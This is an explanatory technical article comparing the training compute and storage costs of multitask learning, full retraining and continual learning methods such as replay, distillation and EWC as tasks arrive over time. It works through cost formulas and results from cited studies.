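# The training cost of multitask and continual learning when tasks arrive over time

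## Learning tasks together and learning them as they arrive

Multitask learning and continual learning are two ways to train one machine-learning model on several tasks. In multitask learning, the model trains on the data from all its tasks mixed together. In continual learning, the model trains on each task as it arrives, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. A task can be anything the model must handle from some date on, such as a skill, a subject area, a new set of categories to recognise or data from the latest period. The choice affects the model's performance and how much computation and storage its owner pays for over the years.

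For example, a company might run a language model with one billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Each month it receives ten billion tokens (word fragments) of new text on a different subject, such as contracts in January, medical notes in February, and computer code in March. The model must do well on every subject so far.

The company could wait until December and train once on all twelve subjects, which is called multitask or joint training. If it cannot wait, it can use full retraining, which means discarding the current model each month and training again from the original starting point on all the data received so far. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, recommended full retraining for tasks that arrive in sequence, provided the data can be stored. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, described retraining from scratch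 on all past and new data as current industry practice.

A warm start uses the same growing dataset but begins each run from last month's weights. Continual training also begins from last month's weights but trains only on the new text. With replay, the company mixes some stored old examples into that new text. Papers use different terms for these methods. Bhatt, Kumari and colleagues (2024) call full retraining "cumulative" learning in *Characterizing Continual Learning Scenarios and Strategies for Audio Analysis*, while Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) call a warm start on all data so far "incremental joint" training in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*.

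### Why new data overwrites old skills

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program runs a small batch of examples through the network, measures the error, works out which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, and moves all the weights a little that way. It then repeats this with the next batch. In February the batches contain only medical notes, so the program adjusts the weights to reduce error on those notes, including weights the network relied on for the contracts. The resulting loss of performance on earlier tasks is called forgetting.

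Forgetting can occur even in a model with only two weights, such as one that predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂ with a and b both starting at zero. Task 1 is the input (1, 1) with correct answer 2, which requires a + b = 2. Task 2 is the input (1, 0), also with answer 2, which requires a = 2. Gradient descent on task 1 raises both weights equally and stops at a = 1, b = 1. Training on task 2 then changes only a, because b has no effect on that input, and stops at a = 2, b = 1, so the model now answers 3 on task 1 instead of 2.

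Setting a = 2 and b = 0 solves both tasks. Training on the two examples together finds this solution, because the error on task 1 pushes b down as a rises. Alternating between the tasks converges to the same solution, with each further round halving the remaining error on task 1. Shuffling the training data has a similar effect in a large network. Every stretch of training includes contracts, medical notes and code, so if performance on any of them slips, the next steps correct it. Replay approximates this effect with a sample of the old data.

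McCloskey and Cohen reported catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, then trained it on sums that include a two. After a single round of training on the second set, its answers to the first were much worse. French (1999) called the forgetting "anything but gradual" in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*.

How much a model forgets depends heavily on what changes between tasks. Forgetting is usually measured as the drop in accuracy on an old task between when the model has just learned it and after a later update, averaged over all such pairs. Bhatt and colleagues measured this on recordings of machines, in two streams of six tasks each. In the first stream, the job was always to tell normal from abnormal sounds, but the recording conditions changed. Plain continual training lost about 9 percentage points of accuracy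 on earlier tasks. In the second stream, each task brought new machine types to identify, and the loss was 55 points. Replay from a store of 2,000 clips cut the losses to about 2 points in the first stream and about 1 point in the second.

Language models also forget, though often less severely. Verwimp and colleagues report that Lazaridou and colleagues trained a model on news from 1969 to 2017, then updated it on news from 2018 and 2019. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell by 10% on the new years but rose by 5% on the old ones. The update therefore made the model worse overall when every year is weighted equally.

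*What are the real problems of continual learning?* collects evidence that large pretrained models forget less than the small networks of earlier research, partly because the gradients of different tasks overlap less in wider networks. Similarly, if task 1 in the two-weight model had used the input (0, 1), the tasks would have changed different weights and the model would have forgotten nothing. The essay also cites studies in which the old knowledge survived inside the network and could be recovered fairly easily by retraining the output layers. A second problem is loss of plasticity, which means that an already trained network learns new data more slowly or less well than a fresh one would.

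Besides avoiding interference, mixing tasks that share a network's inner layers can let them help each other, which is why Caruana valued multitask learning. In a simulated driving problem, a network that also had to predict features such as the road's edges and centre had about 16% less steering error than the best network that learned steering alone.

Hess and colleagues argue that continual training misses this benefit even when nothing is forgotten. They trained small networks to tell odd from even digits in clean images, then small from large digits in noisy images, and tested them on telling odd from even digits in noisy images. To rule out forgetting, they kept a copy of the network from each stage and fitted a simple classifier to the combined outputs of both copies. The combined copies still did worse than a network trained on both tasks together. They built this test to expose the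 effect, but they also found a gap after splitting ordinary image datasets into four random chunks.

### One run at the end, or a current model every month

A single multitask run can process the same number of tokens as continual training, despite multitask training's reputation for being compute-heavy. If the company waits until all twelve bodies of text are in, a multitask run that reads each token once processes 120 billion tokens. Continual training that reads each month's text once also processes 120 billion tokens, just in a different order.

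The two methods need only approximately the same amount of computation, since either may need extra passes over the data to reach its best performance. Caruana noted that a network for many tasks is usually larger than a network for one, so each pass takes more computation, but tasks trained together often need fewer passes. Researchers can also set the amount of training to be equal. Wu, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?*, gave their sequential learner 50 passes over the data for each of five tasks on one image dataset, and their joint learner 250.

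The difference becomes large when the company needs a current model after every arrival. Full retraining then processes January's contracts again in February, March, and every later month. The figures at the end of March, in billions of tokens with one pass per run, are as follows.

| Method | Processed in March | Processed since January | Kept for the March run | Model available every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
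| One multitask run in March | 30 | 30 | 30 | No |
| Full retraining | 30 | 60 | 30 | Yes |
| Warm start on all data | 30 | 60 | 30 | Yes |
| Continual training | 10 | 30 | 10 | Yes |
| Continual training, replaying 2 billion old tokens per update | 12 | 34 | 12 | Yes |

After three months, full retraining has used twice as much compute as continual training, and the ratio keeps growing. A warm start saves compute only if the run can stop earlier than one started from scratch. The table doesn't show whether the continually trained March model can still read a contract.

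### What to count

Training compute is the largest item in most of these comparisons, and the usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Counting training steps instead works only when the models are identical, as Verwimp and colleagues point out, and counting parameters misses the length of training altogether. For language models a simple rule gives the FLOPs of a run:

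C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, splits the factor of six into three equal parts. In the forward pass, the network multiplies each weight by an input value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass takes two more per weight to find how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to correct earlier layers, and another two to find how the error depends on the weight itself.

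One pass over a month's text in the example therefore requires 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A graphics processor with a peak of 300 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed, takes between four and five days to complete it.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) adopted the same formula as one way to estimate training compute under the EU's AI Act. In its worked example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

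*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) still treats the rule as standard practice. It counts a token in D each time the model reads it. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on any given token, it counts only the active weights in N. The rule leaves out part of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for code, gives this part as 6 × S × d × L operations per token, for a text window of S tokens, internal width d and L layers. In a transformer of standard shape, that increases the total by a fraction S/(12d). With a width of 4,096, the increase is about 4% at a window of 2,048 tokens and about two thirds at 32,768. If both methods train the same model with the same window, the correction increases their compute by the same fraction.

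Researchers have tracked stored data far more closely than compute. Verwimp and colleagues examined 77 continual-learning papers from four major conferences. All but three limited the number of stored examples, but more than half did not mention how much computation their methods needed. Caruana had also set computation aside to focus on accuracy. So a method known for efficiency may save only storage.

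Stored models also take up space. The sequential method that Wu and colleagues used keeps a frozen copy of the previous model during each update, and some methods keep a separate model for every task. Merging combines separate models into one, either by averaging their weights or by joining them as experts behind a router that selects which to use.

Tuning means trying different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change. Every trial is a training run, so in December a trial of full retraining takes twelve times as much computation as a trial of a plain continual update. But continual methods add settings of their own. Elastic weight consolidation, one of the methods Bhatt and colleagues tested, restrains changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. On the stream with shifting recording conditions, its final accuracy rose from 67% to 72% as they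 strengthened the restraint. To choose the strength by final accuracy, a developer has to run the whole stream several times, which is impossible while most of the tasks have yet to arrive.

Evaluation also takes compute. A company that tests every subject received so far after each monthly update runs one test in January and twelve in December, or 78 over the year, whichever way it trains. Testing needs only the forward pass, so a test token takes about a third as much compute as a training token.

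The European Commission counts training compute differently. It excludes evaluations and failed experiments but includes the compute used to produce any weights that a model started from. The total for a continually updated model therefore covers its whole training history. If a company retrains a model from random weights in December, the total covers only that run, even if the company did eleven earlier runs. The figure that matters to the company is cumulative compute, which includes all twelve.

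### Multitask training as the "upper bound"

Papers on continual learning usually report two reference scores, a lower one from plain continual training with no protection against forgetting and an upper one from multitask (joint) training. The upper score is called the "upper bound", or sometimes the "oracle", because multitask training sees data that a real learner in the middle of the stream would not yet have. The thesis *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) gives a typical justification: a network reaches the best compromise between tasks when it trains on all their data at once. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2023) argues that joint learning uses strictly more information than any continual method. Momeni and Liu (2025) write in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* that the gap to joint accuracy has hindered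 or even prevented the use of continual learning in applications.

The best possible method with all the data is at least as good as the best method without it, because a learner that holds all the data can always imitate one that does not by reading the tasks in order. This does not show that the usual recipe, shuffling everything and training for a fixed number of passes, is the best method. Tasks can also interfere with each other. Caruana found that an extra training target made a pneumonia model worse on high-risk cases.

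The upper bound set by joint training is thus an assumption to test, and it has already failed in some experiments. Wu and colleagues call it not rigorously justified and found that sequential training often did better on small image datasets. In the machine-identification stream of Bhatt and colleagues, replay reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for joint training. However, replay trained on its stored clips as well as the new ones, so it probably received more training.

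## How the cost of retraining on all past data adds up

With full retraining, each run is larger than the last. Suppose that T tasks arrive one after another, that each brings n training examples, and that every run reads its data once. The first run processes n examples. The second processes 2n, because it reads the first task again, and run number t processes t × n. The total for all T runs is

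n × (1 + 2 + 3 + … + T) = n × T(T + 1)/2

The first and last runs together process n × (T + 1) examples, as do the second and the second-to-last, and so on. The average run therefore processes n × (T + 1)/2 examples, and multiplying by the number of runs, T, gives the right-hand side, n × T(T + 1)/2.

If each of T tasks has n examples, training on each task only when it arrives processes n × T examples. Counted in units of one task's data, full retraining processes 55 units for ten tasks, compared with 10 units without it. For a hundred tasks the totals are 5,050 and 100, so full retraining processes about 92 times as much data when the number of tasks grows tenfold. The ratio of the full retraining total to the other is (T + 1)/2. It doesn't depend on n, or on the number of passes over the data if both methods make the same number. Replay lowers the ratio because it adds some old examples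 to each update.

The company that receives a new subject each month has therefore done 78 units of training by December instead of 12. On a single graphics processor, at 4.6 days per unit, this takes 361 days instead of 56.

*TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula for CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The data come from the web in yearly batches, and each yearly update has a compute budget of C. The full-retraining baseline has a budget of t × C in year t, which adds up to T(T + 1)/2 × C over T years. By this formula, full retraining uses 2.5 times as much compute as yearly updates over four years, and 4 times as much over seven. The paper's results table lists 8.5 × 10¹⁸ operations against 3.4 × 10¹⁸ for four years, and 1.1 × 10²⁰ against 2.7 × 10¹⁹ for seven. These figures match the formula because the researchers set the budgets this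 way, so they don't show how much training each model needed. The number of images also varied from year to year, but stayed within a similar order of magnitude.

Garg and colleagues cite a CLIP model that took 240,000 processor-hours to train, or about a month on 400 processors. If that were the last of seven yearly runs, each on all the data so far, and the data grew by the same amount each year, the seven runs together would take about 960,000 processor-hours.

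Giving every run the same training budget, however much data has accumulated, would avoid the quadratic growth. Garg and colleagues tried this with four years of Flickr photos, starting from random weights each year. The final model classified 5.2% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, compared with 29.2% for the model whose budget had grown with the data. At least at this scale, training from scratch required the larger budget.

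Real tasks also differ in size, so their order of arrival matters, because full retraining processes the first task T times and the last task once. *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (2023) introduces a benchmark of 102 image-recognition tasks with about 2.04 million training images. One task has 112 images, while several have 54,000. If the tasks arrived in random order, full retraining with one pass per run would process about 105 million images on average. A task with 54,000 images would account for 5.5 million of them if it came first and 54,000 if it came last.

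### The latest run and the total so far

The compute needed for each full retraining grows linearly with the number of tasks, so the total compute for all retraining grows with the square of that number. After a hundred tasks, the latest full retraining takes 100 times as much compute as an update on the new task alone, and all the retraining so far has taken 50.5 times as much as updating on each new task alone would have.

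Papers don't always make clear which of these costs they mean. *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) states that multitask training does not increase time complexity, which is true of one joint run after all the datasets have arrived. Bhatt and colleagues list joint training and retraining at every arrival as separate baselines. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) adds up the cost of training a new model for every task and compares the total with the cost of continued training.

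The compute needed for the latest run determines whether retraining can keep up with the data. On one processor, the company's June run takes 28 days and its July run takes 32. From July onwards, each run would still be going when the next month's text arrived. To keep up, the company would have to add processors even though new text arrives at a steady rate.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Pace with Ever-Increasing Data*, measured how much longer it takes to train on all the data so far than on the newest data alone. They trained models to write short descriptions of computer code, using Java functions from open-source projects divided into five datasets that arrive in sequence. With a model called CodeBERT, one pass over the fifth dataset alone took 5 minutes 17 seconds, while a pass over all five took 28 minutes 20 seconds, or 5.4 times as long. With a second model, CodeT5,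 the times were 6 minutes 34 seconds and 45 minutes 40 seconds, a ratio of 7.0. Each run made 15 passes, so the full CodeBERT run took about seven hours on all five datasets, compared with one hour and 19 minutes on the fifth alone.

If training time were proportional to the amount of data, the ratio would be 5.6, since the five datasets contain 154,847 training functions and the fifth has 27,854. That may be slightly too high, because the third dataset's listed size of 39,450 looks like a misprint for 29,450. Its validation set has 3,681 functions, and the researchers used eight training functions for each validation function. With the corrected size, the ratio would be 5.2. CodeBERT's measured ratio fits either figure well. CodeT5 took longer than the amount of data would suggest, and the reason isn't clear from the timings alone.

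Gao and colleagues describe the difference as linear in the number of datasets and put it at about six times, which is the ratio for the fifth run alone. Over all five arrivals, full retraining processes only about three times as many functions as training on each dataset once, close to the formula's (5 + 1)/2.

Raisch, Langtry and colleagues (2025) studied a longer series of updates in *Adapting to Change*, which compares models that predict a building's indoor temperature an hour ahead. They simulated eight houses for five years with a reading every 15 minutes, so each month added roughly the same amount of data, as the formula assumes. They updated the models monthly and timed every update. Methods that used a fixed amount of data took about the same time throughout. Updates took steadily longer for methods that trained on all past data, so their total training time grew quadratically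 with the number of updates.

Training time rose at a rate that depended on how many passes a model needed before it stopped improving, so the rate differed between models that started from random weights and those that started from a network pretrained on 450 other buildings. One method kept only 250 examples from each earlier update, but it also slowed down over time because it compared every training step with its stored examples.

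### Retraining less often

An owner who can tolerate an outdated model can retain less frequent training by retraining after every k-th task instead of after every one. The T/k runs process k tasks, 2k tasks and so on up to T. They take T(T + k)/(2k) units in total, or roughly T²/(2k) if T is much larger than k. With a hundred tasks and a run after every tenth, the exact total is 550 units instead of 5,050, but between runs the model lacks up to nine of the tasks that have already arrived.

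The table shows this exchange for several schedules over a hundred equal tasks.

| Full retraining takes place | Total cost in units | Most tasks missing at any time |
|---|---|---|
| After every task | 5,050 | 0 |
| After every 5th task | 1,050 | 4 |
| After every 10th task | 550 | 9 |
| After every 20th task | 300 | 19 |
| After tasks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 | 127 | 36 |
| Once, after task 100 | 100 | 99 |

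The first increases in the retraining interval save the most. Over a hundred tasks, retraining after every fifth task instead of every task saves 4,000 units, while going from every tenth to every twentieth saves 250. With any fixed interval, the total cost still grows quadratically. By task 1,000, retraining after every tenth task takes 50,500 units, again about 50 times as much as training on each task once. To stop this ratio from growing, the owner has to lengthen the intervals as data accumulate. Retraining whenever the data have doubled does this, but after a hundred tasks the model has not been trained on the latest 36.

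How much accuracy an outdated model loses depends on what the new data contain, and in retail forecasting it may lose very little. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting*, tested ten kinds of model on 28,298 daily sales series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers, with schedules ranging from continuous retraining to none. Less frequent retraining kept forecasts about as accurate and used less computing. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), which builds on this work, reports that periodic retraining can reduce computing by up to 75%. If every run uses about the same amount of computing, retraining a quarter as often would save that much.

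These models forecast sales of the same products week after week. Zanotti kept only daily series with at least two years of data and weekly series with at least three, so the models rarely had to forecast anything entirely new. A month-old forecasting model lacks some recent sales figures, but if the company skips the March run, its language model won't have been trained on computer code at all.

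The building models are closer to the retail case. Raisch and colleagues compared updates every one, two and three months. Over 60 months of data, retraining on everything would mean processing a total of 1,830 months of readings if done monthly, 930 if done every two months and 630 if done every three. Monthly updates gave the lowest average error on their main measure, but updating every two months was only slightly worse, so to save computation they chose that interval for a larger test with 40 houses.

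Verwimp and colleagues describe industrial systems that retrain when monitoring detects a change in the incoming data, rather than on a fixed schedule. The number of runs then depends on how often the data changes, which makes the total cost harder to predict. Each run still costs more than the one before if it trains on all past data.

### A large starting dataset

Verwimp and colleagues point out that newly gathered data are typically much smaller than the original dataset. Suppose a model starts with 100 units of data and then receives ten additions of one unit each. Training on the original data once and on each addition as it arrives requires processing 110 units. Full retraining after each addition requires processing 100 + 101 + … + 110 = 1,155 units, which is 10.5 times as much, compared with 5.5 times for ten equal tasks.

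With a large starting dataset, total training compute grows almost linearly at first, because each run uses about as much compute as the original. The quadratic term becomes important only once the added data is about as large as the starting dataset. Full retraining is more wasteful here than with equally sized tasks, because nearly all of each run is spent on data that the previous model was already trained on.

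*TiC-LM* (2025) tests ways to update language models on web text that arrives month by month from May 2013. One of its continual runs used 220 billion tokens, half of them in the first month, on the assumption that developers start with plenty of data and want a useful model early. For comparison, the researchers trained seven models from scratch, each on as many tokens as the continual run had used by a particular month. Together, the seven used 1.16 trillion tokens, 5.3 times as many as the continual run. They averaged about 166 billion tokens each, and even a model matched to the first month would have used 110 billion, two thirds of that average. The total therefore depended mainly on the number of models, and the researchers trained far fewer than one a month.

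### Data that multiply

Some streams grow by a roughly constant percentage instead of a constant amount. A young service whose users double every year might collect data this way. If the total amount of data grows by a factor g between runs, each run costs g times as much as the one before. Counting backwards from a last run of cost L, the total is

L × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) < L × g/(g − 1)

If the data double between runs, retraining on all past data takes less than twice the compute of training on each batch once, however many runs there are. For example, ten runs on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 units of data process 1,023 units in total, while training on each batch once processes 512. Each run still takes twice as much compute as the one before, but only because there is twice as much data.

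The result depends on how much the data grow between runs, so frequent retraining can make it much less favourable. Data that double in a year grow by only about 6% in a month, so monthly retraining gives a factor close to 18 instead of 2. Slower growth also raises the factor. Gao and colleagues cite a rise in the number of programming interfaces in Java's standard development kit from 211 to 4,403 over two decades, which would be about 16% a year at a steady rate. With one full retraining a year, a dataset growing at that rate would have a factor of about 7.

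This relief doesn't apply to streams that supply data at a constant rate. A thermometer that takes a reading every 15 minutes collects as much data in its tenth year as in its first, and so does a shop that records daily sales of the same products. The yearly web batches that Garg and colleagues used are also closer to equal additions than to repeated doubling.

### Models that grow with their data

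All these totals assume a model of constant size. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that larger models and larger datasets tend to improve performance, but that the computation they require becomes prohibitive. If an owner enlarges the model in proportion to the data, both factors in the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D rise together. Run t then trains a model t times as large on t times as much data, and costs t² units. The total is

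1 + 4 + 9 + … + T² = T(T + 1)(2T + 1)/6

For large T, the total is about T³/3. Ten tasks take 385 units and a hundred take 338,350. The company would finish the year with 12 billion parameters, and its December run alone would take 144 units, or 667 days on the processor that completed January's run in under five days.

Most of this increase would occur even without repeated retraining. Training the largest model once on all hundred tasks takes 10,000 units, and all hundred runs together take about 34 times as much as that last run. With a model of constant size, the runs together take 50.5 times as much as the last one. Repeated retraining adds proportionally less when the model grows because the early runs train smaller models.

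A developer that releases a larger language model with each generation comes closest to this case, although its models may not grow exactly in proportion to its data. *TiC-CLIP* and *TiC-LM* keep the model's size fixed within each stream, so their comparisons don't test the cubic estimate.

### Replacing the model and dropping old data

Training only on recent data limits the compute each run needs. Kumar and colleagues describe periodic training from scratch on stored data as a common approach, and give the hypothetical example of a system that forecasts electricity prices. At the end of each month, a new network trains from random weights on the last twelve months of data. It then replaces the old network and predicts the next month's prices.

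With a window of the w most recent tasks, the compute per run rises until the window is full and then stays at w units. From then on, the total after T tasks is w × T − w(w − 1)/2, which grows linearly with T. Over ten years of monthly runs, a twelve-month window takes 1,374 units, compared with 7,260 for full retraining and 120 for training on each month's data once. Each month's data are used in twelve runs and then dropped.

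Kumar and colleagues see two faults in this approach. Each new network gains nothing from the computation spent on earlier ones, which is probably wasteful. It also learns only from the last twelve months of data, so it cannot develop abilities that take longer to build up. They don't consider losing old data harmful in itself. In their view, an agent does well if it remembers what will be useful later, and forgetting information that never becomes relevant again is not catastrophic.

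A window therefore suits electricity prices, where recent data may predict better than old data, but it would work badly for the language-model company. The contracts arrived in the first January, so a year later the window would contain no contracts unless new ones had come in. A continually trained model might still retain some of what it learned from the old contracts, but a network trained from random weights on the last twelve months would have learned nothing from the older text.

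The window can also include older months. In the building experiments, Raisch and colleagues updated the previous month's model on the newest month and three months from around the same time a year earlier. The time per update jumped once, when the first year was complete, and then stayed level. Averaged over five years, this method's error was about 28% lower than that of a model that was never updated. Fine-tuning the pretrained network on the entire history each month did about equally well, but its updates kept getting slower.

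They also simulated renovations that improved the houses' insulation. Readings from before a renovation no longer reflect how the house behaves. Dropping them shortened later updates and made the predictions more accurate, especially in winter.

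## What a continual update costs

*A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the goal of continual learning as updates that take about as much computation as learning only the new examples. But keeping the model from forgetting old tasks takes extra computation, and the amount varies widely between methods.

### The work in each training step

Plain fine-tuning, the simplest form of continual training, uses about as much compute per example as three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and about two for the backward pass.

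Distillation adds a second model to training. In the best-known version, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a frozen copy of the old model also processes each new example, and the training program penalises the new model for giving different outputs. The copy needs only a forward pass, so each example takes as much compute as four forward passes instead of three, which is a third more. The language-model company's eleven updates after January would each take 1.33 units, for a total of 15.7 units by December instead of 12.

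Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the restraint on important weights that Bhatt and colleagues tested, instead adds this penalty to the training error:

λ × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the previous task, Fᵢ is its estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the penalty takes a few operations per weight at each step, regardless of how many examples the step contains. This is negligible for a language model that processes thousands of tokens per step.

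Estimating the importance values takes more compute. After each task, the program runs a forward and backward pass on individual examples and averages the squared gradients. If it uses every example once, this takes as much compute as another pass over the data, which adds a tenth to a ten-pass update and doubles a one-pass update. Using only a sample of the data reduces the computation. Synaptic Intelligence, a related method, avoids the extra pass by collecting its importance values during ordinary training. The original EWC also adds a separate penalty for every earlier task, so the work per step grows with the number of tasks. A later version keeps one running penalty instead.

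Other methods give each task its own parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model and trains a pair of small matrices, called an adapter, beside each large weight matrix. O-LoRA keeps the adapters from all earlier tasks and adds a new one for each new task. According to *TreeLoRA* (2025), training a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one token of the tenth task takes 4.2 million operations with LoRA and 42 million with O-LoRA.

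Those figures must leave out the frozen model, because its forward pass alone takes about 14 billion operations. The backward pass must also carry the error through the frozen layers, which takes another 14 billion. LoRA saves only the remaining third of the usual work, which is calculating changes to the large matrices. Ten O-LoRA adapters therefore increase the total by only about 0.15%, although the adapters' own computation grows quadratically over the whole stream. Distillation adds relatively more computation with LoRA, because the old model's forward pass increases each step by half instead of a third.

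Training a separate model for each task takes no more compute than plain fine-tuning, but storage grows in proportion to the number of tasks, as *CLoG* (2024), a benchmark for image generators, points out.

Operation counts can underestimate the time an update takes. *CE$^4$L* (2026), which tests continual learning on first-person and third-person video, reports 32.7 milliseconds per training batch for plain fine-tuning, 71.9 for LwF and 126.8 for EWC. LwF took 2.2 times as long as fine-tuning, rather than the 1.33 times expected from operation counts, and EWC took 3.9 times as long. The network had only 1.84 million trainable parameters. In a network that small, fixed overheads and memory transfers probably take up much of the time, so these ratios may not hold for large models.

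### Three cost laws for replay

Training on a replayed example takes as much compute as training on a new one. The compute needed for replay therefore depends on how many old examples the program processes, not how many it stores. Suppose each of T tasks has n examples and every update makes one pass.

If each update after the first replays a fixed number of old examples, m, the total is n × T + m × (T − 1), which grows linearly with T. For the company, replaying 2 billion old tokens with each 10 billion new ones brings the total to 14.2 units by December.

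If each update replays a fixed share q of all earlier data, update t processes q × (t − 1) × n old examples. Adding these up gives

n × [T + q × T(T − 1)/2]

The total still grows quadratically with the number of tasks, but with a smaller constant. If each update reprocesses a tenth of the data from earlier tasks, the total for a hundred tasks is 595 units, and from the twelfth task onwards each update processes more old data than new.

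If the share of past data replayed is one, the formula becomes n × T(T + 1)/2, the same as for full retraining. Momeni and Liu describe replay with all past data as equivalent to joint training. The only difference is that replay starts from the old model's weights (a warm start).

| Replayed at each update | Units for 10 tasks | Units for 100 tasks | Units for 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
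| A fixed number, a fifth of a task | 11.8 | 119.8 | 1,199.8 |
| A fixed number, a whole task | 19 | 199 | 1,999 |
| A tenth of all earlier data | 14.5 | 595 | 50,950 |
| All earlier data | 55 | 5,050 | 500,500 |

A short experiment can hide the difference between these laws. Over ten tasks, replaying a tenth of the history at each update takes less total training compute than replaying one task's worth of data, but over a hundred tasks it takes three times as much.

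*Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026) describes a small example of fixed replay, in which a network learned to outline parts of the heart in ultrasound images from three datasets in turn. Each training step combined 16 new images with 8 old ones, so replay increased the work per step by half. Training took 13 minutes on the first dataset, 4.7 hours on the second and 1.9 hours on the third. These times depended on the size of each dataset, not its place in the sequence. For this reason, Raisch and colleagues recommend methods with constant update times for their building models.

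The drawback of replaying a fixed amount of data is that each old task gets a smaller share as more tasks arrive. If every update replays data equal to a fifth of one task, update 100 can include only about 0.2% of each earlier task's data. Smith, Valkov and colleagues (2024) note in *Adaptive Memory Replay for Continual Learning* that a fixed store represents the past less well as tasks accumulate.

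They also point out that an even mix of old and new data doubles the cost of an update, which they consider prohibitive for models that cost millions of dollars to train. They instead drop one new example for each old one added, which keeps the total the same. During training, they estimate how much the model has forgotten of each earlier dataset and replay more from the datasets it has forgotten most. They drop more new examples to offset the compute these estimates use. They report up to 10% less forgetting with the same compute as plain fine-tuning, although the model trains on less of the new data.

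### Methods that cost more than one joint run

By 2023, continual-learning methods had become much better at limiting forgetting. Harun, Gallardo and colleagues compared methods on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of about 1.28 million images in a thousand classes, in *How Efficient Are Today's Continual Learning Algorithms?* (2023). The images arrived in ten batches of a hundred classes each, and every method used ResNet-18, a standard image network. They took the results for most methods from the original papers. They counted updates over the nine batches after the first, where one update is one backward pass on one image. The joint run, in contrast, trained once on all ten batches together.

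iCaRL, End-to-End, BiC and WA combine distillation with replay from 20,000 stored images. DER adds a new network for every batch. REMIND freezes the early layers and trains the later ones on compressed features. Accuracy in the table means that the right class was among the model's top five guesses.

| Method | Updates, in millions | Approximate passes per batch | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
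| One joint run | 115 | 90 | 89.1% |
| REMIND | 59 | not comparable | 79.4% |
| iCaRL | 80 | 60 | 44.0% |
| End-to-End | 93 | 70 | 52.3% |
| BiC | 120 | 90 | 73.2% |
| WA | 133 | 100 | 81.1% |
| DER without pruning | 213 | 160 | 82.9% |

The number of passes over each batch, calculated from the update counts and the sizes of the batches, explains most of the differences. Nine batches of about 128,000 images, each with 20,000 replayed images added, total 1.33 million images per pass, slightly more than the whole dataset. A method therefore saves nothing if it makes as many passes over each batch as the joint run makes over the full data. BiC makes as many passes as the joint run, and WA and DER make more.

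Counting updates also misses some of the work. If End-to-End runs the old model on every image, it does as much work as about 124 million plain updates, more than the joint run. The undercount is larger for DER, because each image passes through all the networks built so far. With the older networks frozen, a DER update in the tenth batch takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, four times the work of a plain update. If DER spreads its updates evenly over the batches, it does as much work in total as about 570 million plain updates.

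Harun and colleagues argue that a continual system is hard to justify if it uses more computation than a joint run. That holds for an owner who can wait for all the data, but one who needs a model after every batch would have to retrain nine times after the first run. At 90 passes each, those nine runs take about 623 million updates. Compared with that total, WA and BiC save most of the compute and REMIND saves over 90%, while DER saves little if the count includes all its forward passes. All of them end with lower accuracy than the joint run.

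### Equal budgets favour simple replay

In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) fixed the compute for each update and let every method keep all past data. They used ResNet-50, an image network, already trained on ImageNet-1K. In two streams, it had to learn another thousand ImageNet classes over 20 steps, with 60,000 new images per step. The images arrived in random order in one stream and class by class in the other. A third stream contained 580,000 landmark photographs in order of upload date, 29,000 per step.

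The budget was 400 training iterations per step for ImageNet and 100 for landmarks, with 1,500 images in each iteration. An ImageNet update could process 600,000 images, a quarter of the images stored by the last step. The 20 updates together processed 12 million images. Full retraining at every step, with one pass over the stored images each time, would have processed 36.6 million.

The simple baseline drew images at random from everything stored so far, with equal numbers from each class, and trained on them normally. More elaborate methods got fewer iterations to offset their extra computation. For example, some choose which old images to replay by running three times as many as they need through the current model and keeping the best third. The three forward passes per chosen image take as much compute as training on it, so these methods got half the iterations.

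None of the elaborate methods consistently beat the baseline. On the shuffled ImageNet stream, the baseline averaged 55.9% accuracy and the best distillation method averaged 54.9%. The averages were 64.9% and 64.0% when classes arrived in turn, and 35.7% and 26.4% on landmarks. The baseline also won on landmarks with the stream split into 50 or 200 steps and the same total compute.

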